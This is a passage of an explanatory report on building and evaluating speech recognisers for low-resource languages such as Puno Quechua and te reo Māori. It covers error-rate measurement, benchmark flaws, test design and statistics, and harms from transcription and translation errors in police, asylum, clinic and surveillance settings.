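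A village server could be a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card, kept in a school or radio station. A card with 8 GB of memory could hold the small Omnilingual model, while the largest would need a card with about 24 GB, which costs far more and uses more electricity. Meta measured its timings on an expensive data-centre processor, where the standard Omnilingual models with a Transformer decoder take about 0.09 seconds to transcribe each second of speech. An hour of archive recordings would take five to six minutes, or nearly twelve with the version that accepts examples. A cheaper card would be slower, but archive transcription can run overnight.

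Someone speaking to a voice service won't wait that long. Most of these models transcribe a recording after it has finished, so the caller has to stop talking before transcription starts. Gatere's Kenyan recognisers are streaming models, which produce text while the person is still speaking. They wait for about one second of further speech before settling on each piece of text. A shorter wait gives faster replies but generally more errors, because the sounds after a word often help to identify it.

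For a phone service in Puno, the small Omnilingual model on a server looks like the better starting point, since the callers would be new speakers and could use any phone. For drafting transcripts of the remaining Common Voice answers, the fine-tuned model is probably the better choice, since it has already been trained on the same voices. In either case, the team would learn more from testing on an hour of transcribed calls from people outside the training data than from any of the published scores.

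## Measuring how often the recogniser is wrong

A recogniser's word error rate (WER) depends partly on things other than the recogniser, such as the length of the language's words, the transcriber's spelling and the choice of test speakers. The character error rate (CER) avoids some of these problems but has its own. To find out whether people can rely on a recogniser, a team has to look at which words it gets wrong, and for whom.

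### One wrong letter in *parashanmi*

In Cusco Quechua, a close relative of Puno Quechua, *parashanmi* and *parashansi* both mean "it is raining", but a speaker uses the first when they can see the rain and the second when they heard about it from somebody else. Faller (2006), in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality at the Semantics/Pragmatics Interface*, splits each word into *para* (rain), *-sha-* (an action in progress), *-n* (he, she or it) and a final ending for the speaker's source. The ending *-mi* marks direct evidence, *-si* a report and *-chá* a guess. Linguists call these endings evidentials. According to *A reanalysis of Quechuan evidentials*, most Quechuan languages have the same three-way division.

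If somebody says *parashanmi* and the recogniser writes *parashansi*, one letter in ten is wrong. The character error rate (CER) is therefore 10%, but the word error rate (WER) is 100% because the only word is wrong.

When the recogniser writes *parashansi* ("reportedly it is raining") for *parashanmi* ("it is raining", said by an eyewitness), it turns an eyewitness account into a second-hand report. Faller points out that a speaker can follow *parashansi* with "but I don't believe it", which would be odd after *parashanmi*. The WER of 100% overstates the error, because the recogniser got the rain, the time and the grammar right. A mistake in the first word of the English sentence "Reportedly it is raining" would give a WER of only 25%. The CER of 10% understates the error, because the one wrong letter changes the meaning.

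Dropping the ending also changes the meaning, because evidentials are optional and a statement without one implies direct evidence. If the recogniser shortens *parashansi* to *parashan*, hearsay becomes something the speaker apparently saw. Both endings also have short forms, *-n* and *-s*, so sometimes the two meanings differ by one consonant.

Even when no meaning changes, long words push up the WER. If a recogniser has a chance *c* of getting each letter wrong, and the errors fall independently, the chance of at least one error in a word of *L* letters is

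1 − (1 − *c*)^*L*

If 4% of letters are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 18% of five-letter words and 34% of ten-letter words will contain an error. Real errors tend to bunch in the same words, which lowers both figures, but the language with longer words still has a larger share of its words wrong.

The two measures can also rank recognisers differently. When Huaman and colleagues tested ready-made models on Puno Quechua read aloud, MMS got fewer characters wrong than the largest Omnilingual model (5.3% against 6.2%) but more words wrong (35.0% against 26.6%), presumably because its errors were spread over more words. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* compared 37 models on an hour of professionally recorded speech from Mali's constitution. One model had the lowest WER, 46.76%, and another had the lowest CER, 13.00%.

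### Correct words that count as errors

Both measures assume that there is one correct transcript. Voice of India (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, gives the example of a Hindi sentence meaning "he went to the doctor". The human transcriber wrote "doctor" in Latin letters and the recogniser wrote it in Hindi script. Both spellings are acceptable, but the WER is 20%. Spanish words in Quechua speech will also be counted as errors if the transcriber and the recogniser write them differently.

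Quechua spelling also varies. In the published texts that Faller quotes, the suffix for an action in progress appears as *-sha-*, *-chka-* and *-sa-*. If the reference has *parashanmi* and the recogniser writes *parachkanmi*, it has written the same word, but the two-character difference gives a CER of 20%. The error that changed the speaker's source of information gave a CER of only 10%.

Scoring programs usually ignore harmless differences by removing capitals, punctuation and sometimes accents before they compare the texts. This can also remove marks that distinguish one word from another. An article on a synthetic Māori voice, Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), gives *keke*, *kēkē* and *kekē* as words that differ only in the length of their vowels, which the macrons show. A program that strips macrons would treat all three as the same word.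 Stripping apostrophes from Quechua would likewise make *t'anta* identical to *tanta*.

### What FLEURS contains in te reo Māori

FLEURS is a set of recordings in about a hundred languages that developers use to compare multilingual recognisers. Its sentences come from FLoRes-101, an earlier collection of 3,001 Wikipedia sentences that professional translators put into 101 languages. FLEURS is useful because the sentences are the same in every language, anyone can run the test, and it costs almost nothing.

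Duncan and colleagues at Te Hiku Media marked the te reo part as they would mark a language student's work. They found grammar mistakes typical of beginners and intermediate learners, many caused by following English word order. Macrons were often wrong. The translator had used *taumaha* for heavy traffic, but the word describes something physically or emotionally heavy. Māori people came up four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

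The recordings also seemed to have only four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation, and some sentences were misread. In one 15-word passage that Duncan and colleagues quote, the speaker gets five words wrong, including *haehae* (to slash) for *hiahia* (to want). A recogniser that wrote down exactly what this person said would have a WER of 33%, while one that ignored the audio and guessed the intended sentence would have 0%.

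These faults affect every recogniser in the test, so FLEURS can still distinguish a good recogniser from a very poor one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones. It also contains none of the speech Te Hiku most wanted to transcribe.

### Te Hiku's own test set

Te Hiku built a replacement called Te Taumata, with about 10.5 hours of speech from its archive and from community events. Most of it is interviews and conversation, in which people interrupt each other and often answer with a single word such as *āe* (yes). It has four parts:

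- Native Sound has four native speakers born before 1930, who mostly learned te reo at home without the influence of English. Some had public roles in education, broadcasting or politics, and others spoke the informal language of the home.
- The contemporary part has equal numbers of men and women under 65. It covers people who learned te reo as children, often through immersion schools, and people who learned it later.
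- The New Zealand English part has four women and four men with strong local accents, which recognisers trained on other kinds of English handle less well.
- The bilingual part has ten men and three women who switch between te reo and English. The team found this kind of switching mainly at community gatherings, where men usually have the speaking roles.

| | FLEURS, te reo Māori | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
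| Sentences | 1,211 | 4,835 |
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Words | 30,794 | 89,277 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |

Te Hiku used both sets to compare successive versions of its recogniser with OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS. Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for Whisper's large models and 1,000 million for MMS. The team trained it from scratch on its own te reo and English recordings. The model's WER on Te Hiku's benchmark has fallen from 27% for the first version to 10%.

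Newer versions of Te Hiku's model did steadily better on Native Sound but slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on mixed speech. Te Hiku accepted this because its community's priority is the elders' way of speaking. The model also got progressively worse on FLEURS, so a team that looked only at FLEURS would have concluded that the model was getting worse overall.

Duncan and colleagues suggest that the FLEURS scores fell because FLEURS has no native speech of this kind. But part of the fall may be a real loss of accuracy, because the FLEURS readers probably sound more like the younger speakers, and Te Hiku's own test showed a small decline for some of them.

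Te Taumata favours the dialect of the far north, as Duncan and colleagues acknowledge. They don't say whether they kept its 37 speakers out of the training data, and if they didn't, their model had an advantage over Whisper and MMS. Outsiders can't check, because Te Hiku keeps the set private to protect the community's control over it. Te Hiku could answer most of this objection by testing models that outsiders send in.

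### A vendor's 3.1%

ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, a product page for its Scribe recogniser, advertises Māori transcription with "a word error rate of just 3.1% on the FLEURS benchmark". A table further down the page gives Scribe a word error rate of 15.6% for Māori on the same benchmark, and the page also lists Māori among the languages with a rate between 10% and 25%. The 3.1% must therefore refer to something else, perhaps another language or an average of several.

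Scribe's 15.6% is still useful for comparing it with other systems. On the same test, ElevenLabs reports error rates of 36.5% for Whisper's largest model, 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2 and 99.9% for Deepgram's Nova 2. Unless ElevenLabs ran the others badly, Scribe was clearly the best of the four on these recordings. But the table doesn't cover elders, conversation or speech that switches into English. Some of the 15.6% probably comes from the test itself, since the readers sometimes say the wrong words.

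Even a genuine 3.1% error rate for Māori would have been suspicious. To match the written sentences that closely, a recogniser would often have to output what the speakers were meant to read instead of what they said. It could do that if the sentences were in its training data, which is hard to rule out because they are public.

Comparing published figures also requires checking what they count. *BuzzASR* gives Whisper 17.20% on te reo, less than half of ElevenLabs' figure. That is about the gap expected between a character error rate and a word error rate, so the *BuzzASR* figures, including 7.82% for the largest Omnilingual model, are probably character error rates. If so, they don't show whether Omnilingual gets fewer words wrong than Te Hiku's recogniser.

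### Designing an honest test

In their audit protocol for speech recognisers, Cunningham and colleagues start by writing down where people will use the recogniser, which varieties they speak and how much a mistake could hurt them. Only then does anyone choose test recordings. The protocol allows a small community to begin with a modest test, provided it reports the number of speakers, utterances and minutes, the devices and the recording conditions. For a Quechua recogniser, the rest of the work could go like this:

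1. Set aside the test speakers before training starts, and keep all their recordings out of every stage, including pre-training and silver transcripts. The test sentences should be new too. This is awkward for a small collection. Puno's read recordings include so few men and older people that the team would have to record more of them to have enough for both the training data and the test.
2. Record in the conditions of use. A test for a telephone service needs calls over ordinary phone lines, some of them from markets and minibuses. *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* goes further and argues for testing the whole deployed system under realistic conditions. For a clinic's phone line, that means also checking whether callers got what they rang for.
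3. Include the situations that break recognisers. Leoni and colleagues at Te Hiku noticed that their model lost text when a second person began to speak. They built a 60-minute test from radio news items, each with a presenter and usually two interview clips, and ran the items both whole and in pieces of under a minute.
4. Report each variety and group separately. Lee gives Te Hiku's recogniser an accuracy of 92% on te reo and 82% on speech that mixes te reo and English. That is 8 errors in every 100 words against 18, which a single average would hide.
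5. Agree in advance which spellings are acceptable. Fluent writers can list the alternatives, such as *urqu* and *orqo* for "mountain", and the scoring program can accept any of them. They should also list the differences that the program must never ignore, such as the apostrophe in *t'anta*.
6. Count the errors in names, numbers, negation and evidential endings separately.
7. Have fluent speakers read the output and mark which errors change the meaning. Cunningham and colleagues recommend fluent evaluators for every variety, a local expert in the subject where the stakes are high, and a technical person to calculate the scores. Where evaluators disagree, the community's own evaluators settle it and write down their reasons.
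8. Publish the range of uncertainty with every score.

The separate counts use the same arithmetic as the WER, restricted to one kind of item. For evidentials:

evidential error rate = endings that are missing, added or wrong / endings actually spoken

For tone languages, Cunningham and colleagues describe a tone error rate, which measures mistakes in pitch that change a word's meaning. Word error rate (WER) counts these mistakes together with other errors.

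Errors in negation need to be counted separately because losing one word or ending can reverse or confuse a statement. In Faller's example *manan creinichu* (I don't believe it), the negation consists of *mana* and the ending *-chu*. The same ending forms yes-or-no questions, so if the recogniser drops *manan*, the remaining *creinichu* looks like a question.

Separate error counts for numbers, names and evidentials are less reliable because a short test contains few of each. A recogniser that gets one number in ten wrong would still get all 30 numbers in a test right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score is weak evidence that a recogniser is fit to take down dosages. The team can record extra sentences full of numbers, names or evidentials, but it should report the results separately because they would distort the overall WER.

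### How much a 16-minute test can show

On the 16-minute test of radio and social media clips from Puno, the largest Omnilingual model had a WER of 23.7% and the best fine-tuned model 27.4%. Huaman and colleagues give no range of uncertainty for either figure. If the test has about 1,440 words (a guess based on 90 words a minute) and every word were an independent trial, the usual 95% range for the Omnilingual model would be

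0.237 ± 1.96 × √(0.237 × 0.763 / 1,440) ≈ 0.237 ± 0.022

or 21.5% to 25.9%. For the fine-tuned model it would be 25.1% to 29.7%. The formula is only approximate for WER, which also counts extra words, but it is close enough here.

The bigger problem is that words are not independent. Someone who mumbles, or a clip with music behind it, produces a whole run of errors. Statisticians allow for this with a factor called the design effect:

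design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of words from each speaker, and *ρ* measures how strongly the errors cluster by speaker, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose, as a guess, that the 16 minutes came from ten speakers with 144 words each and that *ρ* was 0.05. The design effect would be 1 + 143 × 0.05 = 8.15, so the 1,440 words would give only as much information as about 177 independent ones. The range for the Omnilingual model would widen to about 17% to 30%, which easily includes the fine-tuned model's score.

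Both models transcribed the same clips, so the team can compare them more precisely speaker by speaker. If the Omnilingual model did better on seven of ten speakers, that would be weak evidence that it is the better model, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. They would produce a split of nine to one or more uneven only about 2% of the time.

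Another method, the bootstrap, uses the size of each difference as well. A program draws ten speakers at random from the ten in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap between the two models' WERs for those speakers. It does this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. If the range includes zero, the test hasn't shown which model is better. With only ten speakers the range is rough, but it gives some idea of the uncertainty in the 3.7-point lead.

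By the same arithmetic, a team should add speakers before it adds minutes. With *ρ* still at 0.05, five minutes from each of ten people would give a range of about ±6.0 points, barely better than the ±6.3 from 16 minutes. One minute from each of 40 people would give ±3.2 points with less audio. At 40 to 60 hours of work per hour of audio, transcribing those 40 minutes from scratch would take 27 to 40 hours, or double that for two independent transcripts. A project that has already spent months collecting speech can usually spare that time.

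### Setting a pass mark

A team should base the recogniser's pass mark on what the user is trying to do. For 90% of ten-question phone calls to finish without an uncorrected mistake, about 98.95% of the answers must end up right. If the service reads answers back and callers correct four mistakes in five, the recogniser needs to get only about 94.8% of answers right. This figure is for whole answers, so a WER of 5% doesn't guarantee it.

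The marks in this table are starting points for discussion, since no study has established them:

| Use | What to measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an archive | Share of known mentions of a person or place that a search finds | 80% in every variety |
| Help with transcription | Transcribers' time with and without a draft, and the errors left afterwards | Faster, with no more errors left |
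| Dictation | Time to produce a correct message, including corrections | Quicker than typing for the intended users |
| Voice service | Calls that finish without an uncorrected mistake | 90%, and higher where a mistake is dangerous |
| Pronunciation teaching | Pairs such as *tanta* and *t'anta* told apart without help from context | 95% for both words in each pair |

A recogniser's whole uncertainty range should meet the required accuracy. If a clinic required a WER below 25% on phone calls, a measured WER of 23.7% with an uncertainty range of 17% to 30% wouldn't be enough. Stricter requirements need longer tests: to show with 95% confidence that a service gets at least 98.95% of answers right, a team would need about 285 correct answers in a row, even if the answers were independent.

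Some faults should also stop a release, however low the average error rate. Leoni and colleagues describe a new version of Te Hiku's recogniser that fixed most of the problems with changes of speaker and lowered the WER. But the language specialists noticed that it no longer handled the local accent. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, saying *hakarongo* for *whakarongo* (to listen), but the spelling keeps the *wh*. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

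The same version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The team would have released the model with that fault, since either word was grammatical in the sentences concerned, but held it back because it misspelt the speech of the people it was for. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound *h* and the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of te reo with plenty of regional variation and over 500 hours of artificially mixed speech, after which the misspelling went away and the WER improved further.

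This is good evidence for letting people who know the language decide whether a model is ready. Judging by its word error rate, the model had seemed ready for release, and the engineers might well have released it. At Te Hiku, two or three language specialists and three or four engineers read the results together, and a model isn't ready until the specialists are satisfied. The specialists answer to the five tribes that own the station.

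Puno has no equivalent body, so a clinic there would have to assemble one. It could include Quechua speakers who expect to call, some of them with little Spanish, and a nurse who knows which mistakes are dangerous. The developers should explain what is technically possible and calculate the scores, but they have an obvious interest in the system passing. Cunningham and colleagues want communities to help decide whether a system goes into use at all. They warn that participation can become a way to make a decision somebody has already made look respectable. Agreeing the pass marks in writing before anyone sees the results is a simple protection against that.

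A panel can also be too strict. If callers with little Spanish currently get no service, a recogniser that sends one call in four to a person may still be a large improvement, and rejecting it until it works as well as English recognisers do would leave them with nothing. The panel should therefore also measure the present arrangement, including how often a Spanish-speaking receptionist misunderstands a Quechua-speaking caller, because that is a fairer comparison than a score from another language.

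## What errors do to users, and how to limit the harm

A recogniser that passes its tests will still make mistakes. The harm they do depends largely on whether anybody notices in time. People who can't read the transcript have the most to gain from a voice service, but they are also the least able to check the transcript for errors.

### Which failures a user can notice

The most common failure is a wrong or missing word. The error is more dangerous when the result still makes sense, because a reader will probably stop and question nonsense. Suppose a mother tells a clinic's phone line that her son weighs *kimsa chunka pichqayuq* (35) kilos, and the recogniser drops *kimsa* (three). The record then shows 15 kilos, an ordinary weight for a small child, so a nurse using it to calculate a dose has no reason to doubt it.

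Some recognisers also write fluent text that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. A Transformer decoder is prone to this because it can rely on the text it has already written when the audio contains little usable information. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on English recordings. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented text, and roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses. These figures come from older versions of Whisper and English speech, so they are not current rates for other languages.

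Later work has mostly used recordings with no speech, where any text the model produces is invented. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper's large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the same model did so for 86.88% of theirs. The difference is presumably due to the sounds and settings used. Neither figure is the rate for ordinary phone calls, but phone lines also pick up plenty of audio without speech, such as when a caller puts the phone down to look for a document.

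*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can usually recognise invented text when the recording contains speech, but this assumes that the reviewer knows the language and has time to check. The problem also extends beyond Whisper because many teams build on it, including the Puno researchers, who used it for one of their Quechua models. Gatere reports that the Kenyan recognisers, which have a different design, sometimes wrote too much text for very short recordings. A caller who answers a menu with one word produces such a recording.

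A recogniser may also mistake Quechua for Spanish and output similar-sounding Spanish words. The result can look like a normal, if confused, statement to a clerk who reads only Spanish.

When a recogniser works for one variety of a language but not another, nobody can tell from a single call. A caller from Ayacucho whose calls keep failing doesn't know that callers from Puno get through, and staff see only an average across all callers.

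Finally, a system can recognise the words correctly but misinterpret them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a phrase in Twi, a language of Ghana, that can express admiration but looks like an insult if software interprets it literally. Hindi has a respectful and a familiar word for "you", and a system may treat the two as the same.

| Failure | Can a reader notice? | Can a speaker who doesn't read notice? |
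|---|---|---|
| Wrong word that makes no sense | Usually | Only if the reply is odd too |
| Wrong word that makes sense | Rarely, without the audio | Only if the service reads it back |
| Invented text | Often, if it is off the subject | Only if the service reads it back |
| Wrong language | Yes, if they know what the speaker spoke | Yes, if the reply comes in that language |
| Works for one variety only | Only by comparing many callers | They know that their own call failed, but not why |
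| Right words, wrong meaning | Only if they know the culture | Rarely, until something goes wrong |

### Police searches and asylum claims

Nearly all the well-documented harm comes from machine translation, sometimes of text produced by a speech recogniser, and mostly involves languages with far more data than Quechua. These cases show what can happen when officials act on output that nobody present can check, but not how often a Quechua recogniser would cause such harm.

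The most detailed account is Judge Dubow's (2021) court opinion in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*. In December 2018 a state trooper stopped a driver who spoke only Spanish. The two men passed a phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate. If either paused before finishing a sentence, the app stopped recording and began to translate. It gave no translation for many of the driver's answers, and turned some long ones into short nonsense, including "you already see the see a bear for the girl". The trooper used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage, and the driver said yes. The driver later testified that he thought the trooper only wanted to see it, and that he didn't think he could refuse.

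The trooper found about 39 pounds of marijuana, but the court ruled the consent invalid and excluded the evidence. Translation was one reason, but the trooper had also kept the driver's documents, left him standing in the cold and never told him he could say no. An earlier panel of the same court had found the consent valid. The opinion doesn't separate recognition errors from translation errors, but the missing answers and the trouble with pauses suggest that some errors happened before translation began.

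In a similar case from 2017, a Kansas trooper typed "Can I search the car?" into Google Translate and got a Spanish question closer to "Can I find the car?" A federal court threw out that search too, according to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on an interpreter's blog. But Haynes Boone's *Grosdidier on Using Google Translate to Obtain Search Consents* describes a case in which a court upheld a driver's consent to a trunk search. The trooper had also pointed to his own eyes and then to the trunk, and the driver opened it, so the translation was not the only evidence of what the driver understood.

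The closest case to a speech recogniser failing someone who can't read comes from the US asylum system. In 2023, Context reported on a Brazilian man it called Carlos, who spoke only Portuguese and couldn't read. In immigration detention, he filled out his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a machine translation app. The papers that reached the court had the wrong city and state and reversed some sentences, and Carlos had no way of checking them. His later translator, Samara Zuza, thinks these mistakes are why his first attempts to get released were rejected.

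Zuza works with Respond Crisis Translation, which supplies human translators and so has an interest in how they compare with machines. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* describes a woman who told of abuse by *mi jefe*, a colloquial term for "my father". The machine translated it as "my boss", and officials at first denied her asylum. One of the group's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on, though this is one person's impression. The OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* (2023) classes the asylum errors as incidents that have already harmed people, not as a hazard. How widely US immigration agencies use such tools is unknown.

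For speakers of Indigenous languages, most documented harm in court involves human interpreters, or their absence. *Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026), a study based on interviews, court data and government documents, describes the case of a woman who spoke Mam, a Mayan language of Guatemala and Mexico. She described the same injury twice, but one interpreter said "heel" and another, who spoke a different variety, said "ankle". The judge found her inconsistent and ordered her deportation. A speech recogniser trained on one variety could create the same kind of false inconsistency.

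Kichwa speakers from Ecuador may need two interpreters in American hearings, one from Kichwa to Spanish and one from Spanish to English, and each step can add errors. A machine version would add a third step, speech recognition, before the two translations. If each step kept the meaning of 90% of statements, and the errors were independent, about 73% would arrive intact (0.9³).

### Clinics, call centres and public benefits

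The medical evidence concerns English-language tools already in use. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool that Nabla built on Whisper. Nabla deleted the original audio, for what it called data safety reasons, so doctors couldn't check a doubtful sentence against the recording. The report established that hospitals relied on a recogniser with a known fault, but not that the fault had injured a patient.

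Harm to minority-language speakers from recognition errors in call centres and benefits offices is plausible, but still mainly a prediction. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that banks and government services use automated call centres, where no human may see the transcript. A recognition error can send the caller to the wrong menu or lead to the wrong decision, and many people will hang up. Developers already put weak recognisers online. Gatere runs live versions of the Kikuyu and Dholuo systems despite their high error rates, but only as prototypes that don't provide access to any public service.

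Becker reports that many asylum seekers had to book appointments at the US border through an app, CBP One, which worked only in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. The app didn't use speech recognition, but having to use it made applying practically impossible for many Indigenous people, especially those who didn't read. A benefits line that accepted speech only in Spanish and Cusco Quechua could exclude people from Puno in the same way, even if no transcription errors were recorded.

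### What the Australian Aboriginal English project did

Errors can also make people think less of their own speech. Hutchinson and colleagues cite research in which speakers of mainstream varieties tended to blame the software, while speakers of less accepted varieties sometimes blamed themselves or felt that the computer "doesn't like" how they talk. Most of this evidence comes from African American English. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) found 44 papers on fair recognition for that and similar varieties. Only 11 came from research on how people interact with computers, and 31 were mainly technical. The psychological harm is real but poorly measured, and its size among Aboriginal English speakers is unknown.

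Google and the University of Western Australia designed their project on Aboriginal English with these harms in mind. The team lists eight opportunities, four of which come from using a better recogniser for dictation, transcripts of personal messages, captions and spoken commands. These uses differ in who can catch a mistake. People dictating usually look over the text, and someone reading a cousin's voicemail can often guess what the cousin said. A stranger reading captions may not be able to guess, and with a spoken command there may be no one reading the text. The other four opportunities come from the project itself: paid work, training, more Indigenous control over data, and a better understanding of Indigenous history among the non-Indigenous staff.

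The team also lists nine risks, four in using the recogniser and five in running the project. The table gives the main ones, with the practice the team adopted for each and the weakness of that practice.

| Risk | What the team did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers may not want it | Relied on earlier research and on partners who know the community | Google set the goal, as the team admits |
| The recordings cover too few ways of speaking | Recorded in several regions, with Indigenous fieldworkers, so that people would speak naturally | A few regions can't represent every form |
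| Errors make speakers feel judged | Tried to reduce errors | No tested plan for what an app should do when it still fails |
| Standard spelling removes signs of identity | Wrote transcription rules with community members, and planned to accept variants such as "Blak" for "Black" | Spoken commands still get converted to standard forms |
| Private or sacred stories reach Google | Used picture prompts, and had Indigenous staff check and delete material | Depends on the checkers' time and judgement |
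| The community loses control | The university keeps the recordings and an Indigenous committee advises on their use | Google owns any recogniser it trains on them |

Several of these choices are worth copying. In earlier research, two team members had recorded unstructured yarning, and people told stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide. Those recordings stay closed. Yarning suits the community well, but the team decided it was the wrong way to collect speech for a company to use. An Indigenous-owned firm instead drew prompts about food, fishing, sport and cars, and people could record at home.

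An Indigenous team collected 776 YouTube videos, about 111 hours, mostly in Aboriginal English, to write the transcription rules. The rules keep words such as "unna" and "inni", which speakers add to the ends of sentences and which a standard transcript would probably drop. The advisory committee meets every three months. All the fieldworkers are First Nations people, and one, Glenys Collard, is also a project leader and co-author.

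Some of the protection is weaker than it sounds. The research agreement has a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, but it commits the parties only to work together on how far Australian protocols should apply. The team expects the recordings to be openly available, subject to the committee's advice, which would make later uses hard to control. The 2025 paper is good evidence of how to run such a project considerately, but it can't show that the practices reduced harm because it describes a design that has no users yet and reports no error rates.

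It also leaves open whether some speakers would rather switch to standard English when they talk to a machine, because that is faster.

### Effects on the language

A bilingual caller in Puno could just speak Spanish. Switching is sensible for one caller, but it could harm the minority language if everyone did it. People who know that a machine is listening often change how they speak, and Hutchinson and colleagues cite studies in which speakers avoided informal or minority forms. In their audit framework, Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people who give up on a service stop sending it speech and corrections, so the recogniser improves least for them. The short-term behaviour is well documented, but no long-term study shows that a recogniser speeds up language loss, and schools and employers surely matter much more.

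A recogniser can also favour one variety of a language. If the only Quechua recogniser on people's phones works best for Cusco speakers and writes in Cusco spelling, teachers, journalists and software companies may start to treat that variety as correct Quechua. Dictionaries and schoolbooks have favoured particular varieties for centuries, but a recogniser also makes errors when people speak another variety, so they can't simply ignore the standard.

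Machine errors can also enter the training data for later systems. The risk is greatest for small languages, because they have so little human writing to outweigh the mistakes. Suppose people have written 100,000 words of Puno Quechua online, and a radio station publishes uncorrected automatic subtitles for 200 hours of programmes. At 90 words a minute, that adds 1.08 million words. At a word error rate of 23.7%, the best result so far on Puno radio and social media clips, the subtitles would contain about 256,000 errors, more than twice the number of words people had written. Silver transcripts carry the same risk, but the team at least knows which transcripts a machine made.

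Something similar has already happened with machine translation. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia had deleted most of its articles, and that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written many of them with translation software. Projects can reduce the problem by labelling machine transcripts as such in the file itself and keeping uncorrected ones off the public web.

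### Speech surveillance

A recogniser that lets a grandmother phone a clinic also lets others search her phone calls. The clearest evidence that governments want this for small languages is Babel, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. It paid teams to build keyword search software for telephone conversations, quickly and with little transcribed speech, in languages including Pashto, Kurmanji Kurdish, Tagalog, Haitian Creole, Zulu, Dholuo and Guarani.

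The choice of languages doesn't show whom the agencies meant to monitor. Pashto and Kurdish were spoken where American forces were fighting, but Lithuanian was also on the list, and a programme meant to work for any language needs examples with different sounds and grammar. The funder and the task are better evidence of the programme's purpose, since an intelligence agency was paying for keyword search in phone calls. Researchers also benefited considerably, because the recordings later became available for ordinary work on languages that had very little data.

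Surveillance, like archive search, can work with a poor recogniser, because it needs only a few words from each call. The errors harm the people it flags. Suppose 50 calls in 100,000 contain a suspicious word, and the software finds 40 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 200 of the other calls. It would flag about 540 calls, and in roughly 500 of them, or 93%, nobody said a suspicious word.

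Two cases involving written posts show how officials can misuse machine translation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, according to The Professional Interpreter. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the original, and the police released him after several hours. ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* reports that US immigration officials used Google Translate to vet refugees' social media posts. When ProPublica tested it on an Urdu post about a childhood with both spankings and love, it produced "The beating is too big and the love is too windy".

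Better accuracy would reduce false accusations but make monitoring easier. Cunningham and colleagues therefore say that a community may reasonably prefer that a system not recognise some of its speech. Te Hiku Media's ban on surveillance through its service is one way to act on that preference, though it can't bind an agency that trains its own recogniser. A clinic can act more directly by collecting only the data it needs, deleting it on time, and refusing, where the law allows, to give recordings to the police without a court order.

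### Safeguards and what each can catch

Keeping the audio lets people settle disputes afterwards. The Pennsylvania court could compare what the driver said with what the app produced because the patrol car had recorded the stop. Recording doesn't prevent mistakes, and it creates a private file that others may want. A clinic could keep the recording of each call until the time for complaints has passed, then delete it.

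A human interpreter can ask what a word means or admit not knowing it, which no recogniser does reliably. One Mam interpreter told Becker that in that case she would contact someone from the speaker's own town or tell the court. But an interpreter who speaks the wrong variety can also do serious harm, and poor phone lines make subtle differences in sound hard to hear. The service should let the interpreter and the speaker talk for a minute before anything important begins, and ask each separately whether they understand the other.

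Reading the text back aloud is the safeguard that helps people who can't read. It can catch wrong words, missing words and invented text, provided that the voice speaks the caller's variety. It fails when people agree out of politeness or fear. In Democracy Now!'s *A Translation Crisis at the Border*, a reporter describes a Mam-speaking father with limited Spanish who was afraid and answered "yes" to many of the border agents' questions. The agents took away his two-year-old daughter. A machine that asks "Is that right?" can prompt the same response.

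The earlier estimate that a voice service could manage with about 5% of answers wrong assumed that callers correct four mistakes in five. If they correct only one in five, 4% of answers stay wrong instead of 1%. Asking callers for information is better than asking them to agree, for example by having them say the child's weight again and comparing the two answers. This would still miss a mistake that the recogniser makes twice, so a person also needs to check any dose.

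**Confidence thresholds** use the score that many recognisers can attach to each answer. Answers below the threshold go to a member of staff. Suppose the recogniser gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a threshold sends 200 answers to staff, including 42 of the wrong ones. Of the 800 it handles alone, 8 are wrong, or 1%. The result depends on how reliable the scores are, and a model may give a high score to text it has invented. The team should also check whether the service refers some groups to staff more often than others, such as older callers, because those groups get slower service.

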